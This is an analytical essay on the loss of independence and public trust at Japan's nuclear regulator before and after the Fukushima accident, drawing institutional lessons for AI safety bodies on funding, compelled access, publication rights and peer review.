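# What the loss of trust in Japan's nuclear regulator suggests for AI safety regulators

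## What makes a safety regulator independent, capable and trusted

A safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a hazardous activity may go ahead, and on what conditions. From 2001 to 2012, Japan's nuclear safety regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and a tsunami cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. Nuclear fuel melted, hydrogen exploded, and public trust in the government and the power companies collapsed. Kiyoshi Kurokawa chaired a commission set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, which concluded that the regulators had served the industry instead of protecting the public. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) restates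 that conclusion. A new regulator replaced NISA in September 2012.

Many AI safety bodies are now in roughly the position NISA was in. Some are offices inside ministries that also want their country's AI industry to grow. Others can examine a model only if the frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) agrees, and some take the developer's money or work on its premises. All of these are dependent regulators, meaning that they have safety duties but no legal protection from a promoting ministry, from politicians or from the firms they check. Their work may still be good, since NISA's failure had causes besides its place inside a ministry. But the similarity is close enough to make it worth asking what exactly NISA lacked, which requires distinguishing a few terms that people often confuse.

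### What a regulator does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for nuclear safety, lists a regulator's functions, which can be summarised as five tasks that apply to other hazards with little change. The regulator sets rules and revises them in light of experience and international standards. It obtains evidence from operators, who must demonstrate that a plant is safe before running it, and from its own inspections, some of them unannounced. It decides whether to authorise facilities, which may not operate without its approval unless the rules exempt them. It takes enforcement action, which includes ordering repairs to address risks that nobody foresaw when the plant was licensed. It also informs and consults the public about the risks and its own decisions.

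Other bodies do parts of a regulator's job. A tester measures something and reports the result. An auditor compares what an organisation does with a set of criteria, usually written by somebody else. A standards body writes criteria but can't make anyone follow them. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), which was part of the government, was close to a standards body. It wrote the country's nuclear safety guidelines until 2012 but, as Kurokawa and Ninomiya complain, never established legally binding rules. Any of these bodies can do its job very well and still leave the public unprotected, because somebody with the power to stop a dangerous activity has to act on its findings. Several of the best-known AI safety bodies are testers in this sense.

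### Independent of whom, and on paper or in practice

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. IAEA guidance goes further, as Bacon-Dussault, a lawyer at Canada's nuclear regulator, explains in the comparison *Independence of Nuclear Regulators*: the regulator must be able to make decisions without undue pressure from the government, promoters or opponents of nuclear power, or the companies it licenses. It need not be entirely outside government. Bacon-Dussault acknowledges that each country can interpret "effective" separation in its own way.

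A regulator can be independent of some groups but not others. Japan's new nuclear regulator was separated in 2012 from METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But it is not fully independent of politicians, because the environment minister still controls its secretariat's budget and appointments, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021), a Japanese review ten years after the accident. In practice, politicians left the Swiss Competition Commission largely alone, yet when Maggetti analysed newspaper coverage from 2006 and 2007, the press treated it as less credible than its British counterpart. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) suggests that a regulator must also appear independent of industry to be seen as credible.

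Funding that protects a regulator from political pressure can expose it to pressure from the companies it regulates. Around 2012, according to Bacon-Dussault, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised 90 per cent of its budget from fees on those companies. Bacon-Dussault counts this in favour of its independence, since politicians find it harder to put financial pressure on a body that doesn't live mainly on taxes. The companies can't use the fees as leverage either, because the law requires them to pay, whereas a company that hires its own assessor can withhold payment if it is displeased.

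The other distinction is between formal and working independence. Formal independence is legal protection from direction, dismissal or budget pressure by ministers, promoters or industry. A regulator has working independence if it decides against their wishes when the evidence calls for it. Researchers measure formal independence from statutes, which set the length of the head's term, who appoints and dismisses the head, who can overturn decisions and where the budget comes from. To assess working independence, they look at factors such as how often staff move between the agency and the firms it regulates, how often the two sides meet, and who influences the agency's budget and organisation.

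A regulator's formal independence need not match its independence in practice. Maggetti compared the two for 16 European regulators of finance, telecommunications and competition, looking at independence from politicians. Formal independence accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in independence in practice, and the relation was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With so few cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real link, and none of the 16 was a safety regulator, so the individual cases are more informative than the trend. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent in practice than on paper. Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications agency had strong legal protection, but it did not make them independent in practice. A later survey of 48 regulators, the OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), also treats independence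 as something an agency has to practise throughout its life, because undue pressure can arise at many points.

Legal protection still matters because it is the part of independence that a parliament can vote for, and safety regulators seem to get less of it than others. Gilardi found food-safety and environmental agencies in Europe formally less independent than energy, telecommunications and financial ones. He argues that this is because governments grant independence largely to make their promises credible to investors, for example when they open a state monopoly to competition. People who live near a hazard also need credible promises, but governments aren't trying to attract their investment.

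Gilardi and Maggetti add that an agency cannot serve both politicians and industry, so one with little independence from politicians should have considerable independence from industry. This seems wrong, or at least incomplete, for NISA. Its ministry and the nuclear industry both wanted reactors to run, and an agency can easily serve both when they want the same thing. Whether the comparison with AI holds depends partly on how often governments and AI companies want the same thing.

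Even full independence would not have been enough. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice, and had more than 2,500 staff and strong powers. Critics still blamed it for a "light-touch" approach and for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

### Capture by interest and capture by ignorance

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. The idea is usually traced to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase doesn't appear in it. Stigler proposed that regulation as a rule "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his cases was road haulage. American states limited the weight of trucks in the early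 1930s, and Stigler found stricter limits where the average railway haul was short, which is where trucks took most business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

The railways in that example wanted rules that would hold back a rival, but a captured safety regulator tends to have rules that are too weak or that nobody applies. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this corrosive capture, and they think people diagnose all kinds of capture far too readily. Their definition requires regulation to move repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should therefore say what the public interest was and show that policy moved away from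 it and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. Showing that firms do well under their rules is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Where it is weak, the public is still better off than with no regulation at all, and the sensible response is to repair the regulation.

Their test is a good guard against lazy accusations, but it leaves out regulators that see the world as the industry does because they have no other way of seeing it. This matters a great deal in technical fields. An article in ProMarket describes the problem at the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's excessive sensitivity to the financial sector's fears seemed to come from the information itself, much of which regulators have to get from industry, rather than from officials moving to and from banks or from pressure in Congress.

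The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization supported NISA's plant inspections. Six months after the accident, it emerged that its inspectors had been using a checklist nearly identical to one that the power companies had prepared at the agency's request. Many of its employees had previously worked for power companies or reactor builders, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation infers that these ties helped to shape the list in the companies' favour. Even if that inference is wrong, the copying is damaging, because whoever writes the checklist decides what the inspector will not look at, without needing to offer a bribe or a job. The agency lacked what the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls technical independence, meaning that a regulator doesn't rely on others for its technical judgments.

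"Capture" here covers both regulators swayed by corruption or favours and regulators swayed by their own ignorance, partly because the two are hard to tell apart from outside, but they need different remedies. A ban on moving between the regulator and the industry helps against corruption and favours but may make ignorance worse, especially in a young field where most of the people who understand the technology have worked for the companies that make it.

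### Trust and whether the regulator deserves it

A regulator can have the public's trust without being trustworthy, which means deserving that trust. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament in London, the philosopher Onora O'Neill says that people should place and refuse trust intelligently, by judging whether somebody is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. She thinks it is the wrong aim simply to increase trust, which is what politicians usually mean by "rebuilding" it. *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture on the same theme, applies the point to auditors and argues that an audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy. That seems right, and it implies that a safety body that reassures people without good grounds is worse than no body at all.

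The Sasakawa review, drawing on work by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and a colleague, separates trust in competence from trust in intent. Trust in competence is the belief that the operator and the government can run a reactor safely. Trust in intent is the belief that both mean well and will share what they know about the risks. People can lose one kind of trust without losing the other. They stop trusting a company with excellent engineers once they suspect it of hiding inconvenient findings, and they have little reason to trust an honest agency that cannot follow the engineering.

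Before 2011 Japan seemed to have both kinds of trust. But much of it rested on what the Japanese call the myth of nuclear safety, the belief, without scientific evidence, that severe accidents could not happen in Japanese plants. The power companies spoke often with residents near their reactors and mostly told them that the reactors were safe. TEPCO admitted in a 2013 reform plan that it had been unable to disclose newly found risks because it expected disclosure to bring demands for excessive measures and perhaps a long shutdown. The trust was therefore undeserved, at least in part, and the need to maintain it gave TEPCO a reason to withhold information that people needed to decide whether to trust. An opinion poll in 2010 could not have shown that the trust was undeserved. According to one answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, warranted trust should rest on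 good evidence, but the residents had been given reassurance instead.

### Five questions for any safety body

This suggests five questions that apply to both a nuclear commission and an AI testing institute. Independence in practice shows only in decisions, so a full answer to each question needs both the written rule and a case in which someone challenged it.

1. Who can direct it, dismiss its leaders or cut its budget? This is formal independence, and one can mostly read it off a statute or a contract. Around 2012, for instance, a US president could remove a nuclear commissioner only for cause, and political disagreement did not count as one.

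2. Where do its evidence and expertise come from? A regulator will always need information from the firms. What matters is whether it has people who can tell when that information is incomplete, and some means of checking it that the firms did not design.

3. What can it compel? The IAEA's list takes for granted that a regulator can inspect without notice, demand proof of safety before it grants permission and order corrections afterwards. Access that depends on a company's consent may be generous for years and then end in the week when it is most needed.

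4. What can it publish without permission? A publication right is the power to publish findings without the consent of a minister or of the company examined. If people hear only what the company has cleared, a clean report and a suppressed one look the same to them.

5. Who compares its rules with the best elsewhere? In nuclear power the IAEA organises peer review missions, in which foreign regulators visit and compare a country's regulator with international standards. Contact of this kind may protect independence as well as quality. Gilardi and Maggetti report that the agencies most independent of industry in practice were the ones most active in European networks of regulators, and they think that such networks supply expertise and allies. The influence could also run the other way, with independent-minded agencies more eager to join. Either way, a regulator that compares itself only with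 its own past has little chance of noticing that its rules have fallen behind.

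## How Japan's nuclear safety rules fell behind other countries'

Japan's regulators had many chances to compare their rules with other countries'. They commented on draft IAEA standards, visited the American regulator and hosted a peer review mission in 2007, and at least once they had a note stating exactly where Japanese practice differed. Even so, most of the rules did not change. The first reason was how the government had divided the work of regulation.

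### Who did what

*Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter in the 2012 final report of the cabinet's investigation committee, describes how the old system worked. Yotaro Hatamura chaired the committee, which was separate from the Diet's. NISA was set up in January 2001, when a reorganisation of the ministries put METI in charge of safety at nuclear power plants. METI placed it within the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. NISA reviewed and inspected plants, but it relied on the NSC's guides instead of writing its own, and waited for the NSC to revise them when they needed changing.

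The NSC sat in the Cabinet Office, outside METI. It had five commissioners, whom the prime minister appointed with the Diet's consent, and a secretariat of about 100. It wrote the guides, checked NISA's work, and could send recommendations to ministries through the prime minister. But it set itself no deadlines. The guide on where reactors could be built dated from 1964. The NSC tried to revise it from 1979 to 1985 and again from 1992 to 1997, gave up, and had begun a third attempt when the earthquake struck. Neither agency was clearly responsible for an outdated rule, because NISA could say it was following the guide and the NSC could say it only gave advice.

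TEPCO and the other utilities that ran the plants did much of their bargaining with the regulators through the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The Diet's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) described the federation as an unregulated lobbying association and held it partly responsible for the accident.

Few people at NISA stayed long enough to argue with the companies' engineers on equal terms. About 140 of its staff worked on nuclear safety at first, and later about 260. The specialists it hired in mid-career belonged to NISA, but METI moved the other officials around the whole ministry, normally every two or three years. The agency's heads changed as often. Morimoto and Sawada (2021), in *Requirement for Qualification and Expertise of Nuclear Regulatory Body*, a commentary first published in Japanese in 2011, list five directors general between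 January 2001 and the accident. American commissioners served five-year terms, French commissioners served six-year terms, and the head of the Swedish regulator stayed seven years on average. One of NISA's five heads, Kazuo Matsunaga, left in 2005 after 15 months and was vice-minister of METI when the tsunami struck. Even if nobody ever said so, an official with that sort of career ahead had little reason to cause trouble for the ministry.

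Senior regulators also used to retire into top jobs in the industry, a custom called *amakudari* ("descent from heaven"). Acton and Hibbs (2012) wrote in *Preventing Another Fukushima* that this had stopped, but that safety experts from industry still took jobs at the regulator, the reverse practice called *amaagari* ("ascent to heaven"). They considered these experts irreplaceable but thought NISA had probably come to depend on them too much.

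NISA's workload was another reason the rules fell behind. It regulated industrial safety in general, so the same directors handled accidents with gas water heaters and problems with reactors. Between 2002 and 2007 it dealt with TEPCO's falsified inspection records, a fatal pipe rupture at the Mihama plant, an earthquake that made the reactors at Onagawa shut down automatically, and another that started a fire at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In November 2006 NISA ordered all the power companies to check their own records for more falsification. Because of the work this caused, a study group on the use of risk estimates in regulation did not meet again until September 2010.

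### The NSC chairman's testimony

Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC, testified before the Diet commission on February 15, 2012, and apologised. According to AP, he conceded that Japan's requirements were outdated and below global standards, that the NSC had told operators they need not consider massive tsunamis or lengthy power cuts, and that safety inspections relied on techniques "from 30 years ago". He said that while other countries tightened their rules, "we ended up wasting our time looking for excuses" not to.

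According to Eco-Business, he attributed this to a "convoy system", in which the utilities proposed the cheapest standards, the authorities approved them, and the utilities then cited the approval as their reason for doing nothing more.

Madarame's testimony is hard to dismiss because he was admitting faults in his own commission's guidelines. But he was not under oath, and he had an interest in spreading the blame. The Japan Times noted that he faulted bureaucrats and utilities for not heeding calls for better preparation. The history of the individual rules supports most of what he said, though the foreign rules were not always as good as he implied.

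### Severe accidents

A severe accident is one that exceeds what the plant was designed to handle and badly damages the reactor core. In 1991 an NSC panel decided that utilities should use their own expertise to prepare for such accidents, and that the authorities should not regulate the details. The utilities prepared only for accidents that begin inside the plant, such as those caused by an operator's mistake, and not for those caused by earthquakes or tsunamis.

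At first this was because Japanese engineers in 1992 had no established way to estimate how likely an earthquake was to cause a severe accident. About ten years later they more or less had one. Shunsuke Kondo, who had chaired the NSC's committee on safety goals, told the government committee that the method was good enough by then, and that he had meant to include earthquakes in the second round of each plant's ten-yearly safety reviews. But in 2003 NISA responded to TEPCO's falsified records by making those reviews a legal duty, which looked like tougher regulation. At the same time it stopped evaluating the operators' risk assessments itself, which removed the one occasion on which it would have examined them closely. From then on its inspectors mainly confirmed that the operators had followed their own procedures.

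Meanwhile, the IAEA was drafting a guide, published in 2009, that called for plans to cover accidents from any cause, including natural disasters, and to cover the spent fuel in storage pools. In March 2007 a Japanese panel met to prepare comments on the draft. One of its papers said that the IAEA's draft covered fires, earthquakes and floods, while Japan covered only internal events in a running reactor. Japan did not mention this difference in the comments it sent in April 2007 or May 2008. In August 2008 it accepted the draft apart from some technical points.

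Outside experts raised the matter again in October 2008, when the NSC was examining the plans for a new reactor at Tomari in Hokkaido, but they met only once. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who chaired the NSC at the time, later explained that no more new reactors were expected, that the staff were busy with earthquake re-checks, and that tackling severe accidents seriously would have become "a monumental task". Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's head at the time of the accident, said new precautions were also hard to introduce because officials had always told local residents that the plants were safe, and each new precaution raised the question of why nobody had needed it before.

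NISA began preparing binding rules in 2010. The utilities lobbied through their federation to slow the work because they feared lawsuits and expensive changes to reactors already in operation. The tsunami struck on March 11, 2011, a week before NISA's team had planned to hold a public discussion.

### Long power cuts

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power, from both the grid and the emergency generators. From 1977, Japan's design guide required reactors to survive only a short blackout, which reviewers took to mean about 30 minutes. In 1988, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began requiring plants to withstand a blackout for two, four, six or eight hours, depending on their design. An NSC working group considered the difference and concluded in 1993 that 30 minutes was still enough. It argued that Japan's grid and generators were very reliable, and that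 its plants could in practice last five hours or more.

While the group was working, the NSC's secretariat had sent the utilities a questionnaire asking them to explain why 30 minutes was no problem "currently and in the future". Kansai Electric replied that it could not establish a firm basis for the figure. TEPCO replied that the figure was fine as long as safety margins did not shrink, and gave reasoning that closely resembles the final text. The government committee accepts that the group may still have reached its own judgment, but considers the request improper for a regulator.

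The Diet commission attributes a request of this kind to NISA, and adds that NISA handed over the evidence only after the commission used its legal power to demand it. This is probably the same episode, in which case NISA had inherited the papers, since it did not exist until 2001. The habit would then be older than NISA and would not have depended on METI, because the NSC's secretariat was part of the Science and Technology Agency at the time of the request.

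Morimoto and Sawada point out that the IAEA later advised regulators to allow for a blackout even where the power supply is very reliable. Japan had argued that its reliable power supply made this unnecessary, and it continued to leave longer blackouts to the operators' discretion.

### The American "B.5.b" measures

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare for losing large areas to explosions or fire. Section B.5.b of the February 2002 order called for plants to have equipment and staff ready, and ways to keep cooling the reactor core and spent fuel if the normal systems were lost. The NRC kept these measures secret. A NISA deputy director general learned something about them on a visit in March 2006, and NISA obtained the briefing material the following January. More officials visited in May 2008, and one remembered being told not to take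 notes or record. When NISA later asked for the text itself, the NRC refused.

The Diet commission criticizes NISA for not passing the measures on to TEPCO, and thinks the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. This would have been harder than the commission makes it sound, because NISA never had the text. But secrecy excuses NISA only until March 2009, when the NRC published similar requirements among its ordinary safety rules, although the detailed guidance stayed secret until May 2011.

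NISA seems to have treated the subject as a matter of aircraft and terrorism. Its officials considered terrorism a smaller threat in Japan than in America, and they were short of people to work on it. By January 2011 they had only a step-by-step plan for making regulations. The official in charge of accident management told the government committee that he and his colleagues had thought only of making good use of what was already at a plant. During the first two days of the accident, he saw the value of having pumps and heavy equipment ready to bring in from outside. Kondo, who by then chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, thought NISA should at least have told its own safety staff what it had learned.

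### Evacuation zones

Japan planned evacuations within eight to ten kilometres of a plant, on the assumption that the containment around the reactor would hold. The IAEA set out a different approach in 2002, and in 2007 it suggested distances for large reactors. Under this approach, people within three to five kilometres should leave as soon as the operators see signs of damage to the core, without waiting for a release of radioactive material. In an outer zone reaching up to 30 kilometres, radiation measurements would determine who else had to leave.

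The NSC set up a working group in March 2006, at first to introduce the inner zone. NISA objected strongly, arguing that a large release was extremely unlikely in Japan and that a new zone would make people think the existing plans were inadequate. On May 25, 2006, NISA's head, Kenkichi Hirose, had a working lunch with the NSC. He put the objection as "Don't wake a sleeping child," according to Shizuyo Kusumi, one of the commissioners.

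The government committee found that the NSC did not think much of that argument, but hesitated because the inner zone works only with agreed alarm levels for deciding when to evacuate. Japan had none, and the IAEA was still drafting its advice on them. The Diet commission is more critical, and thinks the NSC was also afraid of alarming residents and stirring up opposition to the use of plutonium fuel. The NSC settled for a sentence noting that early evacuation could be effective in some circumstances, and put the inner zone in an appendix. The group hardly discussed the outer zone. In March 2011 the government extended its evacuation order from 3 kilometres to 10 and then to 20 in less than a day.

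### Tsunamis, earthquakes and old reactors

The lag is harder to determine for tsunamis. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for calculating how high a tsunami could rise at a nuclear plant. The Diet commission objects that the power companies were improperly involved in deciding the method, and that NISA accepted it as a standard without checking whether it was valid.

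Japan's method for calculating tsunami waves was up to date. Japanese experts took it to the IAEA, which included part of it in its 2011 guide on flood hazards, as has rarely happened with a Japanese method. NISA had little to do with this. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 had flooded a reactor site in India, and when the IAEA held a workshop there the next year, NISA did not attend because it was busy with the earthquake at Onagawa. The 2010 draft of the guide also had advice on protecting the plant if the calculation was wrong, such as waterproofing as a second line of defence. A member of NISA's technical support organisation admitted that nobody at either organisation had paid attention to those passages.

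From 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and that one higher than the engineers' estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the cores. But NISA gave TEPCO no specific instructions, published nothing about its evaluations and kept no record of them.

Even a good new rule would not have automatically applied to Fukushima Daiichi, because Japan rarely used backfitting, which means applying new safety rules to plants approved under older ones. The United States applied its 1988 blackout rule to every plant in the country, and required existing plants to adopt the B.5.b measures too. Japan's utilities resisted backfitting because a new requirement implied that running reactors fell short of it. This also explains Suzuki's remark about severe accidents. Dropping a safety question because nobody plans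 to build another reactor makes sense only if one assumes that the answer will apply only to new reactors.

The seismic re-check was the closest Japan came to backfitting. In 2006 the NSC issued a stricter earthquake guide, and NISA told the utilities to check their existing plants against it. Fukushima Daiichi was originally designed for a ground acceleration of 265 gal (one gal is one centimetre per second squared), and TEPCO now assumed 600. In March 2008 TEPCO submitted an interim report on Unit 5 that covered the reactor building and only seven of many important safety installations, and NISA accepted it. Equally limited reports on the other five units followed in June 2009. The full re-check was due that month, but TEPCO postponed it to January 2016 on its own authority, and NISA let it. By March 2011 TEPCO had reinforced nothing on Units 1 to 3. The delay also postponed the tsunami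 assessment, which was to come only in the final report.

Here Japan had no foreign rule to catch up with, and in 2010 the IAEA even adopted a Japanese technique for modelling earthquakes. But foreign regulators had a way to keep track of delays. Morimoto and Sawada describe an NRC programme that ranked unresolved safety issues by cost and benefit and reported periodically to Congress on progress on each. The NRC also reviewed its guidelines about every five years, whereas NISA had no formal system for doing so and kept old requirements as long as they did not contradict new ones.

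### How far this was capture

The Diet commission called the relationship between the regulators and the utilities a typical example of regulatory capture. It found that both had assured everybody that the plants were safe, so they shared an interest in avoiding anything that implied otherwise, and that both put their organisations before the public. The government committee, which examined many of the same events, described an agency too busy and understaffed to address its long-term problems.

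The two explanations fit different rules. Carpenter and Moss would want proof that the industry deliberately pushed policy away from the public interest. The lobbying against severe-accident rules in 2010 probably meets that standard. The blackout report comes close, although the secretariat acted first. The evacuation zones don't seem to meet it, because NISA led the opposition itself and neither inquiry shows that the utilities prompted it. For B.5.b, American secrecy and NISA's own priorities explain the delay well enough.

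Overload doesn't fully excuse NISA either. It found time to fight the NSC's working group, and refusing a postponement of more than six years takes hardly any staff. The Diet commission also traced NISA's capture to a lack of expertise. If that is right, much of the capture came from ignorance, which may explain why people who never took a bribe acted for years as if they had.

### The 2007 peer review

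A peer review mission is supposed to catch this sort of drift. Japan announced in September 2006 that it would invite one, and it took place over six days in June 2007. The visiting experts worked from an IAEA questionnaire and the hosts' self-assessment. They praised the legal framework but found that the division of labour between NISA and the NSC was unclear, especially in the writing of guides, and that staff moved on too quickly to build up the technical ability a regulator needs.

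The reviewers were wrong about NISA's independence. They judged it to be "effectively independent" of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, because the law obliged the minister to put safety first whenever it conflicted with promotion. They suggested only that the law might one day reflect this independence more clearly. But the minister's legal duty was not evidence of what NISA actually did when the two conflicted. A year earlier, NISA's head had argued against better evacuation planning because it would worry people. If the reviewers had asked to see decisions of that kind, they might have reached a different view. Even in 2012, the government committee made the same mistake, concluding that the NSC's checks had in practice secured NISA's independence, while the Diet commission called that independence "a mockery".

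The reviewers also didn't assess Japan against the IAEA's requirements on emergency preparedness, although missions to eight other countries, including France and the United States, used them. The mission to Japan therefore skipped the subject that NISA and the NSC had just been arguing about.

The IAEA's guidelines call for a follow-up mission after about two years. On August 7, 2009, NISA invited one for February 2010, and a preparatory meeting took place in September. On November 25, NISA asked for a postponement, and the IAEA agreed. NISA explained that it was conducting a wider review of its own regulation, and that the seismic re-checks and the restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would take more work than expected. The officials responsible later said the understanding was that they would invite the mission once they felt confident of their answers, which they thought would take two or three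 years. NISA had not sent a new invitation by March 11, 2011. Spain, whose first review came a year after Japan's, had scheduled its follow-up for January 2011.

These reasons are believable, but they show a weakness of reviews held by invitation, because a regulator that has fallen behind is likely to be too busy to host one. The host also influences the scope and supplies much of the evidence. The IAEA could not insist on a review, since its members do not even have to adopt its standards. Japan was also less involved in the IAEA's ordinary work than its size suggested. It paid 12.4 per cent of the regular budget in 2011 but supplied about 5 per cent of the senior staff, and NISA often missed meetings of the committees that write the standards. At the government's *Eighth Meeting of the Investigation Committee* (2012), André-Claude Lacoste, who headed the French regulator and had chaired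 the IAEA's standards commission, said that Japan took less part in that work than one would expect of a country with so many reactors.

Invited reviews can work when the people in charge want to hear bad news. In 1992 a valve at the Barsebäck plant in Sweden opened by accident, and the steam tore off insulation, which then partly blocked the intake of an emergency cooling pump. No country's safety reviews had considered this. The director of the Swedish regulator responded by asking the government for an international review of the regulator's competence. The reviewers found that the regulator did good work but had not written down many of its procedures, so it built a quality management system.

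The World Association of Nuclear Operators, a body of plant operators that review one another, criticised TEPCO's safety culture in 2008. Its team returned in October 2010, five months before the Fukushima accident, and gave safety culture the top mark. The evidence it cited included written principles and awards for staff.

### Whether better rules would have prevented the accident

The Diet commission called the accident "manmade". It concluded that the accident's direct causes were all foreseeable and that the regulators and TEPCO had many chances to prevent it.

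The accounts seismologists gave the government committee make the tsunami, at least, look less foreseeable. Hardly any of them had expected a magnitude-9 earthquake along the Japan Trench. Many believed that earthquakes of that size occur where young, light plates meet, as off Chile, and that what had not happened in the past would not happen in future. They disagreed about smaller earthquakes. In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body warned that a magnitude-8 "tsunami earthquake" could strike anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. Kunihiko Shimazaki agreed, because he thought four centuries of records were too short to rule one out. Others expected such earthquakes only where they had already occurred.

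A separate disaster council then had to decide which earthquakes local authorities should plan for. At its expert panel's second meeting, many members wanted to include areas with no record of such earthquakes. The panel's final report in 2006 left out the Fukushima case because, the secretariat said, a legal duty to plan needs solid grounds. That standard is reasonable for deciding where a town should build shelters, but it is a poor one for a reactor, where one misjudgment by the company can contaminate a region. The Diet commission similarly thought TEPCO should have acted on any risk it could not rule out instead of waiting until the science was settled.

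Copying the foreign rules would not always have been enough. The American blackout rule allowed for snow, hurricanes and tornadoes, but not for earthquakes or floods, and the longest blackout it required plants to withstand was eight hours. TEPCO's procedures already assumed that the batteries at Fukushima Daiichi would last eight hours, or ten at Unit 1. The tsunami also destroyed the battery supply at Units 1, 2 and 4. Morimoto and Sawada therefore doubt that a stricter blackout rule would have prevented the accident, although they think the operators would have coped better. The Diet commission also suspected that the earthquake itself had caused a small coolant leak in Unit 1, which keeping the water out would not have prevented.

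In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees who had sued it over the accident. The court addressed the narrower question of whether the accident would have happened even if the minister had used the available powers to order TEPCO to prepare for the earthquake forecast in 2002. Three of the four judges thought it probably would have, because TEPCO would have built sea walls to fit the forecast, and the real tsunami was far larger and came from more directions. The fourth judge, Mamoru Miura, dissented, holding that the minister could also have required TEPCO to make its buildings watertight, and that this would probably have saved the emergency power.

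So the judges disagreed mostly about what a competent regulator would have demanded besides a wall. Miura's answer looks like the better engineering, and the IAEA's draft guide contained the same idea by 2010, but it is less certain that any minister would have thought of it in time. The majority's reasoning doesn't address most of the lagging rules, because it concerns only one order based on one forecast.

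The argument that better rules could have prevented the accident is strongest for rules that did not depend on predicting the tsunami. Portable pumps and power supplies stored away from the reactors, and crews who had practised cooling and venting a reactor in the dark, would have been useful whatever had cut the power. Nils Diaz, a former chairman of the NRC, said in October 2011 that B.5.b-type measures would have "mitigated" the accident, a weaker claim than that they would have prevented it. The tsunami washed away vehicles and covered the site with debris, and aftershocks kept interrupting the work, so even well-equipped crews might have reached some of the reactors too late. But saving one or two of the three cores that melted would still have made the radioactive release much smaller.

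## How the Japanese public lost trust after March 2011

Few people outside the industry can have known in March 2011 how Japan's nuclear rules compared with other countries'. At first, people judged the authorities by whether anyone told the public what was happening at the plant.

### What the authorities told people during the accident

TEPCO reported a full nuclear emergency to the government at 16:45 on March 11. The government took more than two hours to declare one, and at 21:23 it ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave. By then only about 20 per cent of residents in the town hosting the plant knew there had been an accident, according to the Diet commission. Most people within ten kilometres found out from the next evacuation order, at 5:44 the next morning, which came without an explanation. Many took almost nothing with them because they expected to be home in a few days.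 One resident of Okuma wrote that people would have packed their valuables and locked up if they had heard even one word about a nuclear plant.

As the evacuation zone grew, many residents had to move repeatedly. In the five towns nearest to Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, about 70 per cent of residents had moved at least four times within a year. About half the residents of Namie temporarily went to places with high radiation. Sixty patients died that March from complications of the evacuation. On March 15, the government told people living between 20 and 30 kilometres from the plant to stay indoors. It waited ten days, while supplies ran short, before suggesting that they leave.

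Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, said repeatedly on television that the radiation would have no immediate effects on health. This was probably true, since the commission's estimates of residents' exposure are mostly low. But the government never followed the claim with evidence, and the word "immediate" made people wonder about later effects. A year afterwards, residents of four towns and villages angrily cited the phrase in their comments to the commission. One wrote that it had made people more afraid.

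TEPCO did not publish some of the information it had. On the morning of March 14, pressure was rising in the reactor vessel of Unit 3. TEPCO's records show that it did not tell the public because NISA had banned the release. The prime minister's office had asked TEPCO only to tell it what the press releases contained, so NISA seems to have turned that request into a ban. Radiation at the plant's entrance rose that evening, but TEPCO's 23:00 press release about pumping seawater into Unit 2 did not mention the increase.

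The authorities were also slow to speak of a meltdown. TEPCO's later analysis found that core damage in Unit 1 began at about 18:50 on March 11, but the company did not acknowledge until May that fuel had melted. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff in the first days to avoid the word "meltdown". Part of the delay was due to honest uncertainty, because many of the instruments had no power. But the commission criticized TEPCO for disclosing only confirmed facts and withholding whatever was uncertain or inconvenient. Hardly anything important can be confirmed when the instruments have failed, so disclosing only confirmed facts leaves the public poorly informed, even though it sounds careful.

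### What the radiation forecasts could have shown

The best-remembered information failure concerns SPEEDI, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information, which calculated where radioactive material would spread. It relied on a second system for figures on how much was escaping, and that system failed. The Diet commission considers SPEEDI's results without those figures too unreliable for drawing evacuation zones. Some officials involved had known about this weakness before the accident and had not fixed it. Measurements could not make up for the missing figures either. Only one of Fukushima prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts still worked, the mobile ones were useless until March 15, and the prefecture's one monitoring vehicle had no fuel.

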